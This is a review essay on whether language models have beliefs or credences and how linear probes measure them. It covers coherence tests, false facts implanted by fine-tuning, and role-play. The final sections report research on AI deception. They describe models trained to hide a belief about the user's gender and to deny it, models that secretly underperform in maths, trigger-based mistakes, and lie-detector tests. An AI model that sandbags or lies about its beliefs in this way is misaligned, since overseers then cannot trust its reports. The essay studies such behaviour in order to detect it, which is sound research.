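Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) note in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* that the usual ways of measuring people's credences don't work on language models. We can learn whether someone thinks rain is likelier than snow by letting them choose between a dollar if it rains and a dollar if it snows. A language model can't receive the dollar, and we have no reason to think it would want one. But researchers can inspect and edit its activations, which is much harder to do with a person. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore look for an internal feature that marks statements as true or false, or as more or less likely, and helps determine the output. They propose four standards for judging a candidate, each of which it can meet to varying degrees.

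| Standard | What a researcher would measure | Does it favour credence over truth? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | Agreement with the truth on statements the model should get right | No. Perfect agreement with the truth always scores best |
| Coherence | Whether the values obey logic and probability, and survive rephrasing | No. Truth is coherent too |
| Uniformity | Whether one decoding method works across subjects | No. Either could be uniform |
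| Use | Whether changing the feature changes the output as a change of belief would | Yes. The edit changes the model's opinion but leaves the facts as they are |

Herrmann and Levinstein's accuracy condition corresponds to Harding's information condition, and their use condition is closely related to Harding's. They consider a separate misrepresentation condition redundant, because a feature that marks statements as true or false can always mark one wrongly.

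Their coherence standard covers more than contrast pairs. A method that measures the model's credence in "Paris is in France" and in "Proust was a French author" should also work on the two joined by "and", in either order. It should also give the same value to "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup", even though no rule about "and", "or" and "not" guarantees that the two values match.

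Uniformity would justify using a probe on questions that nobody can check. If the same direction works for cities, numbers and job candidates, we have some reason to trust it on an unfamiliar subject. The existing evidence is somewhat unfavourable. Herrmann and Levinstein cite work by Marks and Tegmark in which the truth direction seemed to differ even between positive and negative statements about cities. But Herrmann and Levinstein regard uniformity as a practical requirement, so a method that looked in different layers for different sentences could still count as uniform if, for example, researchers learned to predict which layer holds the model's verdict on a complex sentence.

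The standards are meant to be used together, since none is enough alone. Azaria and Mitchell's probes, trained for accuracy on data without negations, met the accuracy standard on that data without finding anything that behaved like belief. When Levinstein and Herrmann added negated versions of common facts, the probes' accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, depending on the layer and the training method.

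### Judging belief by truth

The accuracy standard seems odd in a search for beliefs, because a probe that correctly reads a mistaken model gets a lower score for the model's errors. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that we need a starting point, and compare reading a model's beliefs to interpreting a speaker of an unknown language. We would begin by assuming that the speaker is right about whether it is raining or whether there are chairs in the room, though not about monetary policy, and use that to work out what her words mean. Philosophers call this the Principle of Charity. Herrmann and Levinstein add that beliefs are supposed to help explain why language models perform so well, which they could hardly do if most of them were false.

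Another option is to judge beliefs by whether they are reasonable given the training data. That would be fairer to a model trained on misleading text, but it is harder to test because nobody knows which falsehoods a model should believe after training on most of the internet.

The reply is convincing if researchers use accuracy as a threshold on easy statements. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.97 in each of 100 obvious truths. A perfect credence probe would have an average Brier penalty of 0.0009 on them, low enough to pass any sensible threshold, even though a truth probe would score 0. The reply is less convincing if researchers keep the probe with the lowest penalty on hard statements, because that favours probes that correct the model's overconfidence.

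Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge two drawbacks of restricting the test to easy statements. Rival properties such as common opinion still pass, and the test has to leave out claims like "most people won't benefit from taking multi-vitamins", although these are the ones we would most like a model's opinion on. The test also assumes that we can tell what a model ought to find easy. We can't do so for models deliberately trained to hold false beliefs, such as one described by the AI company Anthropic that gives the wrong temperature for baking cakes.

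In a footnote, Herrmann and Levinstein suggest adding statements about which a model couldn't reasonably have a firm belief, such as "There are an even number of stars in the Milky Way". These can distinguish a credence probe, which should output something near 0.5, from a perfect truth probe, which would output 0 or 1 because the number is either odd or even. A probe that always outputs 0.5 would also pass, but it would fail on the easy statements. Using both kinds of statement therefore tests credence better than using either alone, provided that the model really is undecided about the stars.

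### What happens when the feature changes

Herrmann and Levinstein illustrate the use standard with an imagined experiment. A model is advising someone who is about to go out in the rain and can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. Researchers push the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood. If the model now recommends the newspaper, that is evidence it was using the feature as a belief.

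Marks and Tegmark asked a model whether a statement was true and edited the candidate truth direction while it answered. If the model's probabilities for "True" and "False" shift systematically, the direction affects the output. But editing a direction that only prepares the model to output the word "True" would have the same effect. It is more informative to edit the model's opinion of one thing and measure its answer about another, as in the umbrella example.

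A test for credence also has to show that the degree of belief matters. Suppose carrying an umbrella causes 1 unit of inconvenience and getting wet causes 5. Carrying it is worthwhile if the chance of rain is above 1/5, or 0.2. If getting wet causes only 2 units, the threshold is 0.5. If a feature is the model's credence in rain, then as we gradually raise it, the model's advice should switch near 0.2 in the first case and near 0.5 in the second. A feature for categorical belief would switch the advice at the same point in both. The experiment would work only if the model weighs inconvenience sensibly and the edits are small enough not to change its other answers.

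That first requirement is hard to meet because, as Herrmann and Levinstein stress, nobody has a good general account of how a language model turns its beliefs into text. A model trying to tell the truth and a model trying to deceive would both benefit from accurate beliefs, but the same change in belief would change their answers in opposite ways. A grammatical feature is easier to test because we know how editing it should change the output. If we edit the model's representation of "People" from plural to singular, the model should predict "is" instead of "are".

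Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, tested whether changing a model's belief in some facts also changes its belief in what follows from them. They used EntailmentBank, a set of school science questions with supporting facts. For example, one question is when New York has its shortest days, and one supporting fact is that New York lies in the northern hemisphere. In layers 8 to 14 of Llama-2-13b, they pushed the activations for the supporting facts towards "false" along a truth direction, then used the same direction to measure the probability of the answer. The probability fell for answers that the facts supported and rose for answers that they contradicted. The largest average change was a fall of about ten percentage points.

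The direction of the change is what we would expect from a belief. Its size is harder to interpret. The laws of probability relate the credence in a conclusion $H$ to the credence in a premise $Q$:

$$P(H) = P(H \mid Q)\,P(Q) + P(H \mid \text{not } Q)\,\bigl(1-P(Q)\bigr)$$

If a conclusion has probability 0.9 when the premise is true and 0.5 when it is false, then lowering the credence in the premise from 0.95 to 0.05 should lower the credence in the conclusion from 0.88 to 0.52. A fall of only ten points would be too small, but it would be about right if the edit lowered the credence in the premise only to 0.70. The experiment did not measure these quantities separately, so it supports that the direction has a role in inference, but not that its values work as probabilities.

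*When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (Yang, 2025) reports another causal experiment, on when models retract wrong answers. A model did so only when its activations indicated that it "believed" the answer was wrong, and steering this belief changed how often it retracted. Steering towards disbelief also made the model more likely to check its answer further. The belief often disagreed with what the model appeared to know when asked separate factual questions. A model can therefore use a belief feature while writing even when that feature disagrees with the answer it would give if asked directly.

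A feature that a model uses may represent someone else's belief rather than the model's own. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024) trained linear probes on stories in which a character may hold a mistaken belief. The probes could decode both the character's view and that of an all-knowing observer. According to Schouten and colleagues, steering along the probes' directions improved the model's answers about what characters think. A model needs the character's belief to answer such questions, so an edit that changes those answers isn't evidence about the model's own belief. Researchers would have to show that the candidate feature affects answers to questions where only the facts matter, and that the feature for the character's belief does not.

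### The four standards applied

Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, applied Herrmann and Levinstein's standards to models that generate text from left to right. They trained linear probes, with controls, on activations from the running vector that each layer updates and from the outputs of individual attention heads, which move information between tokens.

In the tests of accuracy, large models were strongly sensitive to truth. In the tests of use, steering activations along the probes' directions reliably changed the models' behaviour. Uniformity depended on the training data, since probes trained on diverse data found directions that were consistent across subjects. Coherence was only moderate. The results were most encouraging for single attention heads. Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that the models can have beliefs according to some standard philosophical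 accounts, including a minimal form of functionalism, which defines a belief by what it does.

This is the most direct evidence so far that one kind of feature can meet all four standards to some degree. It is weaker evidence that the feature carries credences, because a yes-or-no belief would also be sensitive to truth, and steering can change behaviour without changing it in proportion to a probability. Coherence is the standard most relevant to credence, and the models did least well on it. Mendozza and Søgaard also measured coherence partly with calibrated probes, and calibration can move a probe's outputs away from the model's credences.

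An artificial setting provides better evidence of graded states. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) gave language models long sequences of symbols from hidden Markov models, which are random processes with a hidden state that changes over time and influences the next symbol. An ideal observer who sees only the symbols keeps a probability for each possible hidden state and updates it after every symbol, so researchers can calculate the right credences. Once a model had read at least 15,000 tokens, the researchers fitted linear probes to 1,000 positions in the sequence and tested them on another 4,000.

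The probes could recover the ideal observer's probabilities from the models' activations. The models might instead track only the probabilities of the next symbol, so the researchers compared 40 processes. When the hidden-state probabilities contained more information than the next-symbol probabilities, the activations did too, by a corresponding amount. In a process called Mess3, where the two sets of probabilities are linearly equivalent, the activations contained no extra information. So language models can represent degrees of probability internally, not only in their outputs. But the experiment is about hidden states in a symbol game, the probes learned from the correct probabilities, and decoding those probabilities doesn't show that the model uses them. The result makes it more plausible that models have credences about capitals and chemical elements, but doesn't show that they do.

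### Are the answers coherent?

A search for coherent credences also can succeed only if the model has some. Most measurements so far are of models' answers. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) tested Jev (the commercial decision model in Kato's experiments) and Qwen3.8-27B (an open language model). They used 100 pairs of sentences and 60 medical research questions, each with three possible labels, exactly one of which applies. For each label, they asked whether it was right and whether it was not right, giving 480 pairs of opposite statements.

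They obtained Qwen's probabilities in two ways, by looking at the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the first token of its answer and by asking it to write down a probability.

| Source of the probabilities | Average distance of the pair's sum from 1 | Pairs with both answers on the same side of 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Jev | 0.064 | 6.7% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, written | 0.122 | 11.9% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, first token | 0.293 | 41.7% |

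The first-token result was very poor. Qwen rejected both the statement and its negation in 196 of the 480 pairs, and it was no more coherent on questions where it was confident. Jev did much better, but its errors were about five times what random variation between repeated requests would produce, and its probabilities for the three labels summed to 1.14 on average.

The disagreement between Qwen's two sets of answers may matter more for probes than the size of either error. The first-token probabilities of a statement and its negation added up to about 0.74 on average, and the written probabilities to about 1.05. At most one set can be the model's credences, and perhaps neither is. Researchers would therefore have to decide which output to trust before they could check a credence probe against it.

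Some models are more coherent than these. Li and colleagues cite a comparison with human judges in which GPT-5's probabilities for a statement and its negation almost always added up to 1. This is a counterexample to the general claim that language models can't obey the negation law, but the comparison didn't test the richer laws.

Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, measured incoherence as the profit a bettor could guarantee by trading against a model's answers. Models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters were already close to coherent when the question format stayed the same. When the bettor could also use negations or compare different formats, the guaranteed profit reached 0.15 per unit staked. It was highest for the 7-billion-parameter model, on facts it was unsure of.

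Dragonevskiy also proves that ordinary training can produce this kind of incoherence. Suppose half of a model's training text comes from an author who asserts a statement, and the other half from an author who denies it, and their styles differ. The best prediction gives a 0.7 probability that the writer will assert the statement when the style belongs to the first author 70% of the time, and 0.3 when the style is the opposite. A bettor can buy a ticket on the statement at 0.3 and sell one at 0.7, gaining 0.4 whether the statement is true or false. More data of the same kind won't remove the gap, because both predictions are correct.

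A model that gives incoherent answers could still have coherent credences, though the answers give no reason to expect them. In this example, 0.7 and 0.3 are good forecasts of what an author will say, and the model might have a single stable credence in the statement that neither answer reveals.

Coherent answers can also mislead. After Dragonevskiy trained models to resist the bettor, the 7-billion-parameter model showed almost no incoherence, but it was also almost completely confident on most questions. Overconfidence probably explains part of its coherence, since answers of 1 and 0 always add up to 1. In an earlier version of the training, half the runs ended in uninformative answers, but adding a term for calibration fixed this.

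### Are the activations coherent?

Tests of activations have to use a probe, so they measure the model and the probe together. It is also unclear what a probe should output when the model has no view. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* introduces a probe with three outputs (true, false and neither) and reports tests on 16 open models. The models encoded truth and falsehood asymmetrically and had a third signal distinct from both. Common two-way probes did not yield a reliable direction that carried over between datasets, and in some settings they did worse than asking the model. Interventions along the new probe's directions affected the models' outputs, which is some evidence that the models use those directions.

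If this is right, it is a problem for contrast-consistent search, whose loss treats any statement that isn't true as false. For a city that doesn't exist, a three-way probe might assign 0.05 to "true" for both "Norminsk is in Jamoates" and its negation, and nearly all the rest to "neither". The consistency term would then be $(0.05+0.05-1)^2 = 0.81$, a heavy penalty for a reasonable description of a model with no belief either way. Outputs of 0.5 and 0.5 would avoid that penalty, but then a model that has never encountered the name would look the same as one with balanced evidence for and against the claim.

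*Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) uses the three-way probe to test coherence in 12 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. It interprets "true" as belief, "false" as disbelief and "neither" as suspended judgement. For pairs of statements $x$ and $P$, the researchers probed $x$, $P$ and the sentence "Given $x$, $P$", then checked whether all the outputs could come from one set of probabilities.

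Their check uses a three-valued logic in which "given $x$, $P$" has the same value as $P$ unless $x$ is false, which makes the conditional neither true nor false. The conditional therefore can't have a greater probability of being true than $P$. For every model and subject they tested, at most 0.21% of the pairs satisfied all the constraints exactly. But even a small violation makes a pair fail, such as when the probe gives $P$ 0.90 and "given $x$, $P$" 0.91. Dies and colleagues therefore also calculated how far the outputs would have to move to become coherent. The typical change, as a root-mean-square over nine probabilities, was 0.015 for the locations of cities, 0.052 for the uses of medicines and 0.062 for the meanings of words.

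Those distances are not directly comparable with the gaps in Qwen's answers, because the logic, the questions and the measure all differ. They do suggest that activations contain something much closer to a coherent set of credences than we would expect from the first-token results. But the probes were supervised and calibrated, so some of the coherence may come from the true labels, which are coherent. Dies and colleagues describe the probes' outputs as estimates of support, not as direct observations of a unique credence inside the model.

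The third category has a similar weakness. The training examples for "neither" were sentences about invented things, such as "Alumil is indicated for the treatment of reticers", so a probe could learn to recognise unfamiliar names. In the thallium example, the model is unsure about a real element, and a probe trained on invented names might not put that statement under "neither".

Dies and colleagues also compared the activations with behaviour. They call a belief stable if the probe still classifies it as sufficiently probable when the prompt adds other statements that the model doesn't reject. They then matched beliefs with similar probabilities but different stability, and had a simulated user challenge the model three times. In 30 of 36 combinations of model and subject, the model's confidence moved more on the less stable beliefs. The individual effects were small and uncertain, and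 the 95% confidence interval was entirely above zero in only 11 combinations. Still, the result links relations among the probed values to what the model does under pressure, which a probe's accuracy can't show.

### Irrelevant sentences move the probes

Credences should respond to relevant context. Someone who learns that New York is in the northern hemisphere should become more confident that its shortest days are in December, but reading a string of random characters should not have that effect. Schouten and colleagues tested whether probes on Llama-2 and OLMo models follow this pattern. They measured how much a probe's output for an answer changed when relevant facts came before the answer, then replaced those facts with scrambled characters or unrelated sentences.

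The results below are for Llama-2-7b on the school science questions. "Reflection" is an unsupervised variant of contrast-consistent search that looks for a boundary that makes the two activations in each pair mirror images. In the last two columns, 1 means the irrelevant text changed the output as much as the relevant facts did.

| Probe | Supported answers | Contradicted answers | Effect of scrambled text | Effect of unrelated sentences |
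| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reflection, trained without facts | 0.55 | 0.45 | 1.04 | 1.22 |
| Reflection, trained with facts | 0.86 | 0.18 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Supervised, trained without facts | 0.78 | 0.24 | 1.04 | 0.90 |
| Supervised, trained with facts | 0.92 | 0.10 | 0.52 | 0.58 |

Without any facts, the probes' average output was about 0.5. All four probes responded to the relevant facts in the right direction, and the ones that had seen facts in training responded strongly. But irrelevant text still affected these probes more than half as much as relevant text did. The larger Llama-2-13b was not consistently better.

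This could mean that the model's credences are that easily disturbed, or that the probes measure a mixture of credence and something else, such as how normal the text looks. Training the probes with context halves some of the errors, which suggests that the choice of probe is at least partly responsible. Either way, a value from a single prompt is an unreliable guide to the model's general opinion, and a researcher should average over irrelevant changes of context before calling the result a credence.

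Schouten and colleagues also tested prompts that declare a fact incorrect. A model could follow the prompt or rely on its own judgment of the fact. In its later layers, the instruction-tuned version of OLMo tended to follow the prompt more than the base version did. A probe on such a model may be measuring what would be true if the prompt were right, which is closer to a supposition than a belief. People also reason from suppositions they don't accept, so this isn't a defect in the model. But such a supposition is another coherent candidate for what the probe measures, and the model demonstrably uses it.

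### Approximate and local beliefs

People's credences aren't perfectly coherent either, but Herrmann and Levinstein argue that they are coherent enough for the concept to be useful. They apply the same standard to language models. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) makes a related case for cautiously attributing beliefs to models. It argues that a model can have a "lean" belief, which does some of what a human belief does but is less rich and integrated. It considers this a real belief, not just a way of speaking.

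Some models match human probability judgements better than others. According to support theory, a psychological account that Li and colleagues use, people's probabilities for a statement and its negation add up to roughly 1, but those for three or more exclusive options add up to more than 1. Jev's answers follow this pattern, with sums of 1.05 and 1.14. Qwen's first-token answers often reject both a statement and its negation, so they don't fit the pattern and aren't coherent enough if human judgement is the standard.

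How much incoherence is tolerable also depends on how precise a claim we want to make. If a model's values for the same statement vary by 0.06 between equivalent measurements, it still makes sense to distinguish a credence of 0.8 from one of 0.3, but not 0.55 from 0.5. The model would have an approximate credence, and reporting it to two decimal places would overstate its precision.

Beliefs could also be local. A model might represent truth in one way for geography and in another for medicine, with each representation coherent and affecting its answers. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that such a model would in some sense have beliefs, but it would not have a single belief-like representation. This would seriously limit an unsupervised probe, because passing every test on capitals and chemical elements would not show whether the model uses the same direction when it estimates the toxicity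 of a new compound.

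## What do probes read when the model's belief is false?

A model's beliefs match the truth on easy facts, so researchers need a false belief to tell which of the two a probe measures. Suppose a model believes that cakes bake at 450°F, although the usual temperature is 350°F. Researchers can train a probe on ordinary facts and then check whether it rates "Cakes bake at 450°F" as true, which matches the model's belief, or as false, which matches the truth.

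To test what a probe reads when the model's belief is false, researchers need evidence that the model really holds the false belief, and they can't get it from the probe without assuming what they want to test. In *Did you lie?*, a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) sort the other sources of evidence into three groups. Behavioural evidence comes from the model's outputs, including its written reasoning. Internal evidence comes from other ways of reading the activations. Instillation evidence comes from how the belief was introduced, for instance through the prompt or through training. They don't claim that any of these is enough alone. A model trained to call the sky green may believe it, may be lying, or may have learned to say it without holding any belief about the sky's colour. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?*,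 a forum post, describes measurement as the core problem, because language models have a collection of belief-like tendencies and few clear beliefs that are easy to check.

Experiments that sound alike can separate different things. The table gives an example from each of four designs.

| Test case | What the model says | What it probably believes | What is true |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training documents give a false baking temperature | 450°F | 450°F | 350°F |
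| A prompt asks the model to play Darwin | The ether carries light | It doesn't | It doesn't |
| Training instils a secret about the user | It doesn't know the user's gender | The user is female | Nothing in the conversation settles it |
| The name "Bob" triggers trained mistakes | The wrong answer | The right answer | The right answer |

The cake is the only example in which the model's belief clearly differs from the truth. In the Darwin and Bob examples, the model's belief matches the truth, but what it says contradicts both.

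### Quirky models

The Bob design is the oldest of the four. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, fine-tuned models with up to 12 billion parameters on 12 sets of questions with two possible answers. If the prompt contained the name "Alice", the training answers were correct. If it contained "Bob", they followed a systematic mistake, such as accepting a sum whose first digit is one too high. (This Alice has nothing to do with the film expert in the prompts of Farquhar and colleagues.)

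Mallen and colleagues then trained probes on Alice prompts and applied them to Bob prompts. A probe that had merely learned to predict the model's answer would follow Bob's mistakes. They measured success as the share of a gap in AUROC that a probe recovers:

$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{\text{AUROC}_{\text{probe}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{floor}}}{\text{AUROC}_{\text{ceiling}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{floor}}}$$

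The floor is the score of a probe trained on Bob's answers in Bob's prompts, and the ceiling is the score of a probe trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts. The best method, a supervised probe on contrast pairs, recovered 89% of the gap between them. In a harder version, the probes were trained only on Alice's easy questions and tested only on Bob's difficult ones. The floor was then 0.53 and the ceiling 0.87, and the best probe scored 0.79, recovering about 75% of the gap.

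CCS recovered 54% in the harder version. When Mallen and colleagues trained it without labels on all the examples, as its inventors intended, the figure dropped to 15%. They conclude that CCS gains nothing directly from being unsupervised. Its advantage is that it rarely follows the model's output, whereas supervised probes on later layers sometimes do.

This is good evidence that a probe can read something other than the answer the model is about to give. It isn't evidence about false beliefs, because the labels are the correct answers, which the model had also learned in training under "Alice". A perfect probe of the truth and a perfect probe of what the model had learned would therefore score about the same.

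It's also unclear whether the model is untruthful under "Bob". Several of the datasets ask questions like "Does Bob think that this city is in the northern hemisphere?" If Bob is a character who makes mistakes about hemispheres, the trained answer correctly reports his opinion. The probe may then be separating a fact from a character's view of it, which is useful but doesn't require the model itself to believe anything false.

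Later tests of lie detectors often keep the same restriction on purpose. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) defines a model's "default belief" as what it consistently says as a helpful assistant with no incentive to lie. The researchers sample five answers to each question and discard the question if the assistant disagrees with the truth. This filter makes sense for finding knowledge that a model contradicts during role-play, but it removes every question on which a truth probe and a belief probe would differ.

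### Implanted facts

One way to give a model a false belief is to fine-tune it on documents that take the falsehood for granted, a technique called synthetic document fine-tuning. Following *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning* (Wang, Griffin and colleagues, 2025), *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) used this technique to implant 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, mostly one at a time. For each fact, a language model wrote news articles, academic papers, textbooks and other documents as if the fact were true. Training used 40,000 of these documents and 40,000 ordinary web pages.

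The false facts varied in plausibility. The least plausible contradicted basic knowledge (gravity follows an inverse cube law). Others were subtle technical falsehoods (Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane from the air) or invented events from shortly before or after the end of the model's original training data. For comparison, Slocum and colleagues also tried to implant the facts with a persuasive prompt and with AlphaEdit, which edits a model's weights directly.

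Most of their tests of belief don't involve a probe. They asked the cake model to write code for a smart oven and to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run. They also told models that their training had included something false and asked them to answer from first principles. In another test, a second model argued against the implanted fact for four turns. The fine-tuned models generally kept using and defending the implanted facts, except for some of the egregious ones. Prompted models used the facts too but often gave them up under pressure, and AlphaEdit did poorly throughout.

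For the probe test, Slocum and colleagues trained supervised linear probes on the fine-tuned model's activations at layer 35, using 200 true and false answers to general-knowledge questions. They then applied the probes to pairs of answers about each implanted fact, one true and one false. They counted a success for the implanted belief only if the probe rated the false answer true and the true answer false. This happened at a high rate for most implanted facts, though again not for the most egregious ones.

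When the model's behaviour suggests a false belief, a standard "truth" probe mostly agrees with the behaviour. This is strong evidence that probes of this kind, at least, don't measure truth about the world, since synthetic text can't change how cakes bake. The result fits categorical belief well, but it also fits credence, because counting reversals doesn't show whether the values come in degrees.

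The result is also consistent with a probe that measures how plausible a sentence is as text. Training on forty thousand documents in which cakes bake at 450°F should make the model find that sentence more probable as text, as well as more credible. Events after the end of the original training data are an especially weak test, because the original model had no information from which a truth probe could have recovered the real versions. Slocum and colleagues had also picked surprising real events, so the original model already found many of the false versions more plausible. Earlier events and technical falsehoods are better tests because the model had seen evidence for the truth, and the probes still switched to classifying the false versions as true.

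We can check the plausibility reading by testing whether the probe's values also move for statements that should follow from the implanted fact. *What happens when you train models on false facts*, a forum post, reports such a test on small models. In a model with 3 billion parameters, the probed beliefs about related matters consistently moved in the expected direction, but so did control beliefs that should not have changed. In Llama-3 8B, the controls were more stable, but the effect on related beliefs was sometimes weak. Neither model quite gave a clean result, with strong movement in related beliefs and none in the controls.

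### Probes trained to catch implanted facts

A standard probe learns only from ordinary facts, so it might miss signs of the truth that remain in the activations. To look for such signs, Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in one smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and added 20 facts they hadn't implanted. They trained each probe on 59 of the 60 facts, labelled by real-world truth, and tested it on the remaining one. This training pushed each probe towards any direction that separates implanted falsehoods from truths.

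These adversarial probes detected most of the false facts. They failed on all the invented events dated after the original training data, and on three of the five dated before it. The summary of Slocum and colleagues' work treats accurate probes as a sign that the model "knows" the real facts, and high error rates as a sign of genuine belief.

That interpretation assumes the probe responds to the model's opinion. The adversarial probe could instead detect traces of the training that implanted the falsehood. The implanted true facts partly guard against this, since a probe that detected only synthetic training would misclassify them. But when Slocum and colleagues examined one of the probes, they found that it relied partly on features for hypothetical scenarios and for how "normal" a text is. The synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and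 the probe may have used this difference. The researchers note that a fact can be distinguishable without the model disbelieving it.

In the same model, a probe trained on ordinary facts can therefore rate an implanted fact true while a probe trained to expose implanted facts rates it false. The second, adversarial probe is the better tool, where it works, for recovering the truth despite the model's mistaken belief, but its higher accuracy may be a defect if the aim is to read that belief. The model's behaviour doesn't always show which reading matches its belief. For example, the gravity model used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

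### Facts supplied in the prompt

The standard probes also classified false facts given in a prompt as true, but the models readily abandoned those facts under pressure. Slocum and colleagues take this to mean that prompting doesn't change the underlying belief. If they are right, the standard probes are measuring something shallower than belief, such as what would be true if the prompt were correct.

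But a belief can be real and still easy to revise. Someone who learns a baking temperature from a stranger might give it a credence of 0.9, then drop to 0.4 when a baker objects. Robustness, like the stability that Dies and colleagues measured, is separate from how high the credence is. So a probe that measures credence in context could still produce the prompt results, though those results count against treating its output as the model's settled opinion.

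Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, looked inside the model without a truth probe. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on synthetic documents about thousands of false facts, each document preceded by its fact in a special tag. They wanted a single model that would believe whatever the tag contained. They measured how often the model acted on a new fact without citing the prompt in its answer or written reasoning. On simple questions, the rate rose from 0.09 in the original model to 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after 10,000.

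Their internal evidence comes from a Jacobian lens, which translates a mid-layer activation into the words it makes more likely in the output. They used it to track how strongly words such as "false", "wrong" and "mistaken" surfaced while the model processed an answer based on the false fact. These words surfaced well above the normal level in the original model. In a model trained on documents about that fact, the words did not surface above that level, so the model treated the tagged falsehood much like a truth. They still did for false facts it hadn't been trained on.

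This supports the behavioural evidence by a different method, since nobody fitted the lens to true and false statements. But the lens detects only explicit signs of rejection, and a model could go along with a supposition without the word "false" appearing. Despite the clean lens reading, the new model gave up tagged facts under pressure more often than models trained on a single fact.

Sutradhar and Roger also used reinforcement learning to stop the model from citing the tag. The reward covered the whole response, including the reasoning, so it trained the model directly on their main behavioural measure of belief. They warn that this makes the measure harder to trust. Likewise, if researchers trained a model until a probe's output indicated belief, that output would no longer be independent evidence of belief.

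### Playing Darwin

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* tests whether a model that speaks as a historical person also comes to believe what that person believed. The main experiments used Llama 3.3 70B, and some were repeated on Qwen 3 8B. The characters were ten historical figures and five generic people from past eras. For each character, the researchers assembled 120 falsehoods that the character would have accepted, such as that the ether carries light waves, and 120 on similar topics that the character would have rejected. Since all 240 statements are false, comparing the two sets varies the character's opinion without varying the truth.

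The researchers trained supervised probes on 800 true and 800 false statements, then rescaled the outputs so that false statements scored 0 on average and true statements scored 1. They also challenged the model's claims ("Are you sure? Many experts disagree.") and asked questions whose answers depended on those claims.

Prompting made Llama identify as the character every time but barely changed the probe's values for the character's beliefs. The study then compared three kinds of training. Persona fine-tuning used 300 questions answered in character. Open Character Training taught the model the voice and worldview set out in a written description of the character, then trained it on in-character reflections about itself. The third kind trained the model on bad medical advice, which produced *emergent misalignment*, bad behavior that extends far beyond the narrow topic of the training.

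| Training | Rise in probe score, Llama | Claims defended, Llama | Reasoning consistent with claims, Llama | Rise in probe score, Qwen | Claims defended, Qwen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Persona fine-tuning | 0.05 | 14% | 35% | 0.04 | 17% |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% | 0.09 | 42% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% | 0.15 | 43% |

The rows use different statements. The statements for character training concern the beliefs of past eras. For emergent misalignment, the rise in probe score comes from statements that deny historical atrocities or endorse the people responsible, while the behavioural figures cover a wider set of falsehoods.

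In ordinary role-play, the probe clearly doesn't follow the model's words. Whether it follows belief or truth is open, because the model's usual opinion about the ether agrees with modern science. The two deeper kinds of training are more informative. The probe's values for falsehoods rise together with the model's willingness to defend and use them, which again favours belief over truth about the world. However, the two measures don't rise in proportion. Character training made Llama defend slightly more of its claims than emergent misalignment did, but raised the probe's score by less than half as much.

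The study's figures give some reason to take seriously its caveat that the probes may track coherence or likelihood instead of belief. After persona fine-tuning, the characters' false beliefs scored 0.43 on Llama. Training had added only 0.05, so they must have scored about 0.38 before it, far above ordinary falsehoods. These scores aren't probabilities, and the format of the statements may explain part of the difference. But a model that has learned modern physics presumably gives the ether little credence. A probe that responds partly to how natural a sentence sounds would give old scientific doctrines an intermediate score like this.

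Two further results reduce this doubt but don't remove it. First, the direction that separates what the characters would accept from what they would reject is almost perpendicular to the truth direction, so the probe isn't just detecting what Darwin would say. Second, the probe's score for a statement helps predict whether the model will stand by it. The model does so about 7% of the time for statements scoring one standard deviation below average, and 27% of the time for those scoring one above. The correlation is weak (0.21) but positive for 14 of the 15 characters. However, a model might also defend claims more readily when they sound natural, so plausibility could produce this correlation too.

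### Hidden beliefs checked before the test

Cooney and colleagues tried to establish what the models believed before testing any lie detector on them. They define a lie as a false statement that the model believes to be false, so testing a lie detector requires models whose statements contradict their beliefs. Many researchers had used models fine-tuned to hide something, with little evidence that the behaviour reflected a belief.

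Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of these models with publicly available weights. For three of them, the creators had checked only that the model behaved as intended. One of those teams wrote that its models "probably don't conceptualise themselves as sandbagging", which means deliberately underperforming. For three others, the creators had kept the secret or the test triggers out of the training data, but the models could still have learned an association without any belief. The strongest case was a model that secretly assumes the user has a particular gender. Even that model, when trained to assume the user is female, treated the user as male in 23% of new test cases. The survey found only thin evidence of belief, but it did not show that the models had no such beliefs. This makes earlier results hard to interpret in both directions. For example, a detector may have "failed"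 to find lies that weren't there.

Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models of their own from Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B, covering seven hidden behaviours. In one, the model reasons in its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before answering) that the user is a woman, and uses feminine forms when it translates the user's sentence into French. When asked directly, it denies having any information about the user's gender. The team removed training examples whose reasoning showed no clear sign of the belief. The models could simply have learned to write such reasoning, so the team also tested them on unfamiliar tasks. The gender models acted on the assumption in 60% of cases on Qwen 3.5 and 78% on Qwen 3.6, and models that secretly underperform in maths reasoned about doing so on 94% of new problems.

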